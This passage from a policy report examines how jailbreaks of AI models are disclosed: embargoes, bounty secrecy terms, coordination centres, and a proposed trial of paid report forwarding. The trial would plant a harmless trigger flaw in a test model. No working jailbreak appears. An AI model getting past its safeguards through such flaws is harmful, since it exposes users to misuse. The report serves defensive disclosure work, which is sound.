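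Governments can test safeguards independently and judge whether a flaw threatens national security. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing. But early notice can also lead to users losing access to a model, as happened after the Amazon report. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the one demonstration attack in the report.

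Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although government researchers also tested its safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them very strong. There was no agreed method for judging how serious the jailbreak was. A developer that has been through such a suspension may be wary of any scheme that pays people to pass reports on to officials. It would help if someone independent reproduced and graded the flaw before the report went to a government, unless attackers were already using it.

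Members of the public can decide which products to trust and press companies to do better. To do so, they need to know that a flaw existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to fix it. They hardly ever need the working prompt, since they can't repair the model themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that finders should be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, while the full prompts and harmful answers stay confidential.

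### How long an embargo should last

An embargo is an agreed period in which only the people who need a report to prepare a fix can see it. For ordinary software, embargoes are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws that the company's AI finds in other people's software, currently sets a limit of 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it isn't, or as soon as a patch is available.

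The policy includes several exceptions that a jailbreak embargo could borrow. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target drops to seven days. A maintainer who is making progress can get two more weeks. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the report to an outside coordinator. If a flaw affects many projects, it aims to tell all of them before publishing. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before releasing full technical details, so users have time to install it.

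These rules apply to flaws that Anthropic reports to others, not to jailbreaks that outsiders report to Anthropic. Anthropic's biological-risk bounty sets no end date for secrecy. The difference is partly justified. Details of an old flaw are fairly harmless once every user has installed a patch, but an old jailbreak may still work on somebody else's model or on a downloaded copy.

But this is a better argument for withholding the prompt than for keeping the whole episode secret. An embargo on a jailbreak could end when the last affected developer has fixed it or when a set deadline passes, whichever comes first. Without the deadline, one slow developer could keep everyone else silent. When the embargo ends, the coordination centre could publish a short description, the list of affected models and the dates of any fixes.

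Hosted models may not need as long an embargo as ordinary software. When a developer changes the safeguards on its own servers, every user gets the change immediately, so the embargo doesn't need another month for people to install it. A short embargo also limits leaks, because recipients have to keep the report secret for less time.

### What the contracts allow

Many finders would need permission to forward a report, because the biological-risk bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic both require non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI (2026) kept this requirement when it turned its programme into a permanent private one in July.

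Under Anthropic's bounty, participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to reveal anything else, including the test questions and the names of other participants. The restriction on names is a serious obstacle to a referral scheme, because Ana can't tell the sponsor which of her colleagues are in the programme.

The terms are also one-sided, because Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, for purposes including safety research. So Anthropic could pass a finder's jailbreak to OpenAI or Google without changing the contract. A sponsor might get more reports shared by asking developers to use this right than by paying finders to forward them.

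Anthropic's rules for other kinds of flaw are much more open. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks lets finders tell other affected developers and requires no secrecy agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws in ordinary software, Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to every AI organisation affected. The company's bug bounty rules of May 2026 also let people report similar flaws elsewhere, but Anthropic asks them not to tell third parties about a flaw in its own systems until it gives written permission.

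| Programme | Payment | Secrecy agreement | Telling another affected developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological-risk jailbreaks | Up to $50,000 | Yes | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic, biological-risk jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | Yes, even after a fix | Only with consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | None | No | Allowed |
| Anthropic, ordinary software flaws | Yes | No, but disclosure needs written confirmation | Allowed for similar flaws in their services |

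A finder with a jailbreak can therefore have a large reward or the freedom to tell other developers, but not both. Cyber jailbreaks are the most promising place to try a forwarding pool, because finders have no bounty to lose and no secrecy agreement to break. But the explicit permission covers only other affected developers, so a sponsor who wanted finders to tell independent red-teamers as well would have to ask Anthropic first.

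In the biological-risk programmes, a sponsor who pays participants to forward reports may be paying them to break their contracts. The developer could then have a legal claim against the participants, and possibly against the sponsor. The sponsor would need the developer's written consent, ideally for a whole class of recipients so that nobody has to ask about each report.

Finders who haven't signed an agreement have more freedom. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* includes a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, so people outside the bounty can at least reach Anthropic. Other developers may offer no such route, and finders can't always be sure that a developer's promise not to sue covers jailbreaks.

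Developers sometimes relax these rules. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the confidentiality terms of its Glasswing programme to let partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under the usual disclosure norms, according to Quartz (2026). A company that accepts this for flaws in critical software might accept something similar for jailbreaks.

### Sending reports through a central body

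The obvious alternative to paid forwarding is for the finder to send one report to a coordination centre, which sends it to everyone affected. Suppose the centre notifies twelve developers. With a 1% chance of a leak from each recipient, including the centre, the total is about 12%. If the report instead reaches the twelve developers by way of forty red-teamers, there are 52 recipients and the chance is about 41%. That takes at least 52 forwards, which cost $2,600 at $50 each. (Each recipient here is an organisation or a person, and an organisation with a large security team may be riskier than 1%.)

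Several bodies do part of this work, but none of them does all of it for jailbreaks.

| Route | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Flaws that affect several companies, including some AI flaws | Operating since 1988 |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw in a general-purpose AI system | Public demo in July 2026, delivering to a few organisations |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws discovered with AI | Getting under way in September 2026 |
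| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Sharing between member companies | In force since March 2025, extent of use unpublished |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Jailbreaks from outside researchers | Proposal only |

The CERT Coordination Center has the most experience and handles reports through a platform called VINCE, to which FLARE-AI now connects. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the process. A finder fills in the FLARE-AI form and chooses to send the report to the Center. Experts there review it and, if they think it is worth pursuing, contact the affected developers and the companies that have built products on their models. They can also give the flaw a standard public identifier and publish a notice.

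The review matters because a finder often doesn't know who else is affected. But with a review, the Center can decide not to take a report further, and the finder may have to wait. A central body also doesn't guarantee that everyone is told at the same time. In the Center's 2025 jailbreak case, the first and last notifications were a month apart.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to suggest recipients based on the report's contents, but the finder makes the final choice and can download the report and send it by hand. The system doesn't keep reports on a central server, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

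Any centre that coordinates fixes has to keep such a collection, however. Suppose it holds 20 unrepaired jailbreaks and has a 1% chance of a breach. On average it leaks 0.2 jailbreaks, the same as if 20 people each held one and had a 1% chance of leaking it. But a breach at the centre exposes all 20 at once, and attackers have more reason to target a larger collection. A centre could reduce the damage by deleting each prompt as soon as every developer has confirmed a fix.

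Gold Eagle mainly handles software flaws that AI has found, whereas a jailbreak is a flaw in an AI system itself. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the US Treasury, the Department of War and CISA run Gold Eagle, and that it discloses flaws through VINCE. It supplements existing disclosure programmes. Anthropic has said it will take part.

Companies that share information through Gold Eagle or privately may want legal protection. A 2015 law protects them from some liability and antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports wide support for renewing it and suggests contracts as a fallback. A sponsor would need to check which protections apply now and whether they cover jailbreaks.

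For large developers, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement comes closest to what a sponsor wants, since a member company can use it to pass on what an outside finder reports. The Forum says on its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page that experts review all its cyber material before publication, in case it would help attackers. This suits an industry body, but the public then depends on the members to decide what is safe to reveal.

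The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would fill the main gaps. It would check submitters' identities, accept reports all year and grade them by a standard that developers had helped to write. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a developer-supported fund, and release statistics on severity and repair times. Developers would have to fund it, accept its grades and loosen their secrecy agreements, and so far none has publicly committed to all three.

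If such a clearinghouse existed, most of the forwarding in Shi and colleagues' model would be unnecessary. A finder would send the report to one place and receive a bounty for sending it, and the clearinghouse would do the rest as part of its job.

### The difficulty with an approved list

A sponsor could try to make paid forwarding safer by paying only for forwards to people on a vetted list. This would keep out most fake identities, since nobody could join just by receiving an invitation, and nobody would earn anything by telling strangers.

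The list would also make the payments much easier to design. If it has 20 names and the pool is $1,000, the sponsor can pay $50 to whoever first gets the report to each person on the list. The total can never exceed $1,000, and telling one more person never reduces what a forwarder earns for telling the others. A fixed fee works because the sponsor knows the length of the list in advance, so the layered shares and moving balances are unnecessary.

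A sponsor with a list of 20 people can send the report to all of them directly. This costs almost nothing, reaches everyone at the same time and doesn't depend on one person remembering to tell another. The sponsor can also record exactly who received the report, and give each person a slightly different copy to help trace a leak. Paying people to forward it would be slower and more expensive.

Leaving the list open makes forwarding useful again, but also brings back the fake identities and leaks. Forwarding helps only to the extent that participants know suitable people whom the sponsor doesn't, and the sponsor hasn't vetted those people.

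Paying people to forward a report adds little, even when the list of red-teamers is split among several organisations. OpenAI sends invitations to its own list of trusted biology red-teamers, and Anthropic keeps the participants in its bounty confidential, so no outsider can see both lists. But a coordination centre could email both companies and ask each to pass a message to its own people. That would do the same job as a forwarding pool that pays dozens of people.

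One compromise is to pay for introductions that don't include the report itself. The sponsor would circulate a short notice, such as "we need someone who understands how this company filters images". Ana would recommend Ben to the coordination centre, which would vet him before sending him anything. Ana would get a fee if Ben turned out to be useful. A careless introduction would waste some of the centre's time but wouldn't reveal the jailbreak. The sponsor would have to write the notice carefully, since an attacker can learn where to look from even a vague hint.

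This resembles the climate contest, which paid members for bringing in people with good proposals, more than it resembles Shi and colleagues' model. The sponsor would have to base the fee on something Ben did, such as confirming that another model was affected, because otherwise Ana could trigger a payment by recommending a cousin who did nothing.

### Where forwarding could still help

Central bodies are good at reaching organisations they already know. Forwarding is most useful when a central body doesn't know whom to contact, or when people won't deal with it.

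It can be hard to get a report to the right person inside a company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they often had to contact someone they knew on the relevant team before a developer paid attention. Most people who find vulnerabilities don't have such contacts, so a red-teamer who knows an engineer at a small developer could keep a report from getting lost in a general inbox. The sponsor could pay the red-teamer when the team responsible for the safeguards replies, since a reply is harder to fake than a forwarded email.

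Forwarding could also help reports get from a finder to a coordination centre. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers hadn't heard of the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that even fewer knew about CERT, CISA or MITRE. A small payment for pointing a finder to the right place wouldn't spread dangerous information, because the person giving the advice doesn't need to see the jailbreak.

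Some finders know where to report but don't want to. Some want anonymity, which only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow. Others object to secrecy agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one person who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Such a finder might give the report to a trusted colleague, who could submit it under the colleague's own name. If two people handle the report and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, this adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of a leak. That is probably better than the finder posting it online.

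Developers may also trust some intermediaries more than others. A company in China might be reluctant to accept reports from a clearinghouse run partly by the US Department of War, but might listen to an independent researcher it has worked with before. Nobody seems to have tested this for jailbreaks. A sponsor could at least ask developers in advance which intermediaries they would accept.

Companies that build products on other firms' models are harder to find than the model developers. One flaw could affect dozens of these products, and a central body may not know about all of them. The model's developer and its customers know about some, and they could share instructions for a fix more widely than the jailbreak itself. However, Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes work backwards from a software patch to the flaw.

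All of these cases involve one or two steps between people who know each other well. A sponsor could pay a fixed fee for each useful result and cap the number of fees. It would have little use for a rule that rewards people five or six steps away, and good reason to worry if an unfixed jailbreak had spread that many steps.

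## A worked trial with forty red-teamers

Suppose a sponsor tries paid forwarding on a small scale. It sets aside $12,000 for one report and tells four red-teamers. Each of them can tell three others, and each of those twelve can tell two more. If no two people share a contact, 40 people hear about the report through 36 forwards. (The sponsor's own four messages don't count as forwards.)

### What each person earns

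The sponsor uses the starter rule, which gives each layer a fixed share of the pool, with β = ½ and *f*(*n*) = 1 + *n*. If everyone tells all their contacts, the payments are as follows:

| Layer | People | Each tells | Layer's share | Each receives | Value of each person's last forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | $6,000 | $1,500 | $300 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | $3,000 | $250 | $79 |
| 3 | 24 | nobody | $1,500 | $62.50 | – |

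The payments add up to $10,500, and the sponsor keeps $1,500.

Ana is in the first layer. When she tells three people, her *f*(*n*) is 4 out of 16, so she gets a quarter of $6,000, or $1,500. If she told only two, she would have 3 out of 15 and get $1,200, so telling the third person is worth $300 to her. Ben is in the second layer, where the *f*(*n*) values of the other 11 people add up to 33. He gets 3/36 of $3,000, or $250, for telling both his contacts and 2/35, or about $171, for telling one.

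Under the rule, most of the money goes to people near the sponsor. The first layer gets $500 for each forward, and the second layer gets $125.

### Forwards that cost $50 or $100

If a forward takes $50 worth of work, Ben should make both of his forwards. They raise his reward from $88 to $250 and cost him $100. His last forward is worth at least $79 whatever his colleagues do, provided he has at least one in his layer.

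If each forward costs him $100 of work, his best choice depends on what the others do. If the others tell all their contacts, he keeps $88 by telling nobody, $71 by telling one person and $50 by telling both. If the others stay silent, telling both contacts raises his reward from $250 to about $643, which more than covers the $200 of work. Forwarding is no longer a dominant strategy in the second layer, although it still is in the first.

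The second layer could settle into a pattern where three people tell both contacts, nine tell only one, and nobody would gain by changing their choice alone. That makes 15 forwards instead of 24, so nine of the 40 people never hear about the report. But the twelve have no obvious way to decide which three should tell both contacts, so the actual number of forwards could be higher or lower.

All 36 forwards together would cost the participants $3,600, less than a third of the pool, but too little of the money depends on the second layer's forwards.

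### Two invented contacts

Now suppose Ben tells both his real contacts and registers two people who don't exist. His own reward rises to 5/38 of $3,000, or about $395. The third layer now appears to have 26 members, so Ben also collects about $58 for each invented person. His total income is about $510, up from $250.

The extra $260 comes from real participants. Each of Ben's 11 colleagues loses about $13, and each of the 24 people in the third layer loses about $5. Losses this small are unlikely to make anyone complain.

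The unspent $1,500 is even easier to exploit. The starter rule reserves $750 for a fourth layer, which is empty in this example. If Chloe, a member of the third layer, invents one contact, that contact gets the whole $750. Her own reward also rises from $62.50 to $120, so she collects $870. A sponsor who uses this rule should announce beforehand that it will pay nobody beyond the third layer.

### A flat fee instead

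The sponsor has already limited how many people each participant can tell. There can be at most 36 forwards, so it can afford a flat fee of up to $12,000/36, or $333, for each one it verifies. If each forward costs the sender $100, a fee of $150 would be enough to make every forward worthwhile, whatever anyone else did.

| | Starter rule | Flat fee of $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments if everyone forwards | $10,500 | $5,400 |
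| Ben's net gain from his last forward, at a cost of $100 | –$21 | $50 |
| Each first-layer member's net gain if all four agree to stay silent | $300 | –$150 |
| Ben's extra income from adding two invented contacts to his real ones | $260 | $0 |

In the third row, the four members of the first layer get $6,000 in total under the starter rule, whether or not they pass the report on. If they agree to stay silent, each saves $300 of work, and the sponsor pays $6,000 for a report that reaches nobody else. Under the flat fee, people who stay silent earn nothing.

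A flat fee doesn't stop people from inventing contacts. Ben can't add invented contacts once he has used both his forwards, but he could use those forwards on invented people and collect $300 without doing the work. Ana could invent three contacts who each tell two more, and collect nine fees. That would earn her $1,350 at $150 a forward and almost $3,000 at $333. The sponsor should therefore set the fee a little above the cost of forwarding, even though the pool would allow a much higher one.

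The starter rule stays within the $12,000 however many people take part, whereas a flat fee needs a limit on forwards to do so. The extra complexity of a layered rule is therefore justified only when the sponsor can neither know nor limit the size of the network. A sponsor circulating an unrepaired jailbreak will nearly always want a limit for safety anyway.

### What to compare

Running the scheme once would show whether people forward reports, but not whether paying them was better than the alternatives. The main alternative is for a coordination centre to send the notifications, perhaps using the FLARE-AI tool from Longpre and colleagues.

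Central notification has an advantage because a chain of messages stops wherever somebody ignores one. An exercise by eduGAIN, which connects the login systems of universities and research bodies around the world, gives a rough idea of the response rate to expect. It asked 61 security contacts, in a test message, to follow a link and solve a simple maths problem (eduGAIN, 2025). Within a week, 36 of them (59%) had done so, all but one within 24 hours. Earlier rounds had reached 75% to 86%, and the organisers suspect that the maths problem, which was new, put some people off.

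If each of the 40 red-teamers has a 59% chance of responding, about 24 will respond to a central notification. With forwarding, someone in the third layer receives the report only if the two people before them both acted, so only about 11 people receive it and respond. Paid forwarders would need a response rate of about 81% to match central notification. They may well reach that rate, since they earn money and hear from someone they know, but the sponsor could also pay people to respond to the coordination centre.

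The centre should contact the central group by the best method available. If it sends emails while red-teamers message their friends, the trial may only show that people ignore emails. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) reports a randomised trial with German website operators in which 59% of those who received a letter about a security problem fixed it within a month, compared with 40% of those who received an email.

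A third group should be able to forward reports without payment, since participants in the HIV-testing trial by Zhou and colleagues recruited contacts even when nobody paid them. Suppose unpaid forwarding reaches 20 people beyond the first layer, and a $150 fee raises this to 30. The sponsor pays the fee for all 30, or $4,500, so each of the ten extra people costs $450.

### How many people a trial needs

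Forty people are too few for a firm conclusion, partly because they don't act independently. If Ana ignores the report, all nine people below her miss it.

Suppose that one method reaches 60% of people and the other 80%. If everyone acted independently, the sponsor would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Statisticians adjust for people who influence one another by multiplying this number by

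1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With an assumed ρ of 0.1 and clusters of 40, the multiplier is 4.9. Each method would then need about ten clusters, or 800 people in total for the two methods.

The sponsor could cut the trial to about 300 people by treating each first contact's branch of ten as a separate cluster and assigning branches to the two methods at random. Each method would need about 15 branches, and the fees would come to at most $20,250. This works with a flat fee, because what happens in one branch doesn't affect payments in another, but not under the starter rule, where all the branches compete for the same money. The branches should also come from separate social circles, or people assigned to one method will pass the report to people assigned to the other.

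Even 300 may be too few. Zhou and colleagues assumed when planning their trial that the number of contacts per participant would have a standard deviation of 0.5, but it was between 0.96 and 2.05. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of participants needed. A first run with 40 people is best treated as a pilot to test the forms, payments and record-keeping.

Repeating the trial with the same 40 people wouldn't solve the problem, because after one round of paid forwarding the sponsor has the names of everyone who registered and can contact them directly. Each round needs new people in order to test whether forwarding finds people the sponsor doesn't know.

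The sponsor also needs to know who could have been reached. Before random assignment, an independent registrar could ask participants for their contacts' names, get those contacts' consent, and withhold the list from the people running the paid group. The coordination centre would use the list for its own group. This favours central notification, since a real centre wouldn't start with such a complete list. The sponsor should therefore record how many of the names the centre could have found by itself.

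### Harmless reports and a good log

The trial should start with reports that would do no damage if they leaked. The sponsor could put a small AI model on its own server and plant a flaw that makes the model reply to a certain prompt with a code word. Each recipient would get a slightly different prompt and code word. Entering the code word would prove that the recipient had received the report and tried it.

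This test is more demanding than asking for a reply. GÉANT, the European research-network organisation that runs eduGAIN, ranks such exercises by depth. The easiest level checks only that an email doesn't bounce. Harder levels require an automatic reply, then an answer from any human, then an answer from someone who knows the subject, and finally a team that can investigate the problem. A forwarded jailbreak report is useful only if it reaches somebody at one of the last two levels.

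People should know that the report is a test. In an earlier exercise, GÉANT asked participants to put "[TEST]" in the subject line of every message. But people may behave better when they know they are in a trial, and they have no bounty to steal. The sponsor could offer $500 to the first person who adapts the prompt to a second test model, and see how often a recipient claims it before the person who forwarded the report. This would give a first estimate of the risk that recipients steal bounties, though $500 won't tempt people as much as $25,000.

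Personal links can record the forwards automatically. *Implementation of web-based respondent driven sampling in epidemiological studies* describes a survey that gave each participant a link that worked three times. Each link carried a code for the recruiter, so the organisers could see who had recruited whom. The forty-person scheme could use the same method, with three uses per link in the first layer and two in the second. Participants would then be unable to register extra people for money.

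The log should record the time of every forward, acknowledgement and successful test to the minute, because dates alone are often too vague. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) compared when attackers exploited software flaws with when fixes appeared. In 89 of 455 usable cases, they couldn't tell which came first because both had the same date. They also looked for the dates on which companies received and acknowledged reports, but found neither for any of 3,758 exploited flaws, so the sponsor has to collect these dates itself from the start. The log should also note whether the finder has made the flaw public or plans to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know this to set priorities, but only two of the 12 reporting systems include a question about it.

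For real reports, the sponsor should use code numbers in the log, store the names separately and delete the link between them once it has settled all payments.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Different real people who enter the right code word, divided by everyone on the registrar's list | Some people read a report and never acknowledge it |
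| Delay | Median time from the sponsor's first message to each person's acknowledgement | Leaving out people who never heard makes a slow method look fast |
| Duplicates | Forwards to people who had already heard, divided by all forwards | Two copies may be useful if the first went unread |
| Leaks | Code words that turn up outside the trial | Most leaks may never come to light |
| Time to fix | Time from the report to the fix, and the share of flaws fixed by a set day | Harmless reports can't show how quickly a developer fixes a live product |

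Counting acknowledgements can seriously understate how many people a report reaches. Maass and colleagues could confirm that 305 recipients had read their messages, because they replied or opened a personal link. Yet about 516 of the 1,055 people they notified fixed the problem, compared with 4.3% of a group that received no message, so many must have acted without replying. The sponsor should therefore contact a sample of people who didn't respond and ask whether they saw the report.

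Even if none of the 40 code words turns up elsewhere, the true chance of a leak could still be as high as 7% per person. At that rate, a real report sent to 40 people would leak about 19 times out of 20. A planted flaw at least makes a leak easy to recognise, whereas somebody else may have discovered a real flaw independently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI has changed vulnerability research, mentions a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

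Time to fix can be measured only once real reports come in. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy distinguish between the vendor's response time (report to acknowledgement) and the time to patch (report to fix). The sponsor should measure time to patch from the report, because if the count started at the acknowledgement, a developer who ignored a report for two months could appear to have fixed the flaw in a week. The sponsor should also plan for a long wait. In a sample of reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives software companies 120 days to fix a flaw, *SoK* found that the yearly median time to fix was between 96 and 119 days. Jailbreak fixes may be quicker, but a trial that ended after a month could miss most of them.

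If the trial uses real reports, the sponsor also can't leave affected developers uninformed for the sake of a comparison. The coordination centre should tell them all immediately, and the trial should vary only how the report reaches other people.

### Signs of faking, collusion and spam

Invented contacts usually do the minimum needed to get paid. The sponsor should look for several acknowledgements from one internet address, contacts who all respond within minutes of each other, shared payment accounts, and branches that use every forward but never contribute anything else. None of these signs proves fraud. *Preventing and detecting fraud in web-based surveys with in-person recruitment* describes a system that gave an entry one point for sharing an internet address with an earlier one, and another if the survey software recognised the browser. The organisers didn't reject such entries automatically,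 since guests at the same hotel could share an address. A careful cheat can also avoid these checks. The fraudster in the Thai survey by Karuchit and colleagues apparently got past the browser check by deleting cookies or using private browsing.

In a small trial, the sponsor can video-call everyone who heard through a forward. Ten-minute calls with all 36 people would take six hours and cost $450 at $75 an hour. If two of the 36 were fake and the sponsor called only ten at random, it would have a 48% chance of speaking to at least one of the fakes. The sponsor should hold payments until the calls are finished, since a longer payment delay seemed to help in the Thai survey.

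The clearest sign of an agreement to stay silent is a group of first contacts who all acknowledge the report but forward nothing. They may just be busy or bound by secrecy agreements, so the sponsor should ask them before drawing conclusions. Another warning sign is a pair of people who always name each other as new contacts in different rounds. Participants who hide real recipients are harder to catch, but if someone enters a code word from another person's copy, people are probably sharing the report outside the log.

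Spam shows up as more forwards without more useful responses. In the test phase, more people would open the report but a smaller share would enter the right code word. With real reports, the sponsor should track the share that recipients fix. *SoK* found that maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of reports that finders sent in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that selected reports more carefully. The programmes also covered different kinds of software and flaws, so selection may not explain the whole gap. But if the share of reports a developer fixes drops sharply after payments begin, the scheme is probably sending that developer more reports than it can use.

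Before the trial, the sponsor should decide what would make it stop or scale back. It could suspend payments to a branch after one confirmed fake, stop forwarding entirely after one confirmed leak of a real report, and send fewer reports to any developer that asks for a pause. It should also set a maximum price for each extra person reached, because otherwise it could count almost any increase in reach as a success.
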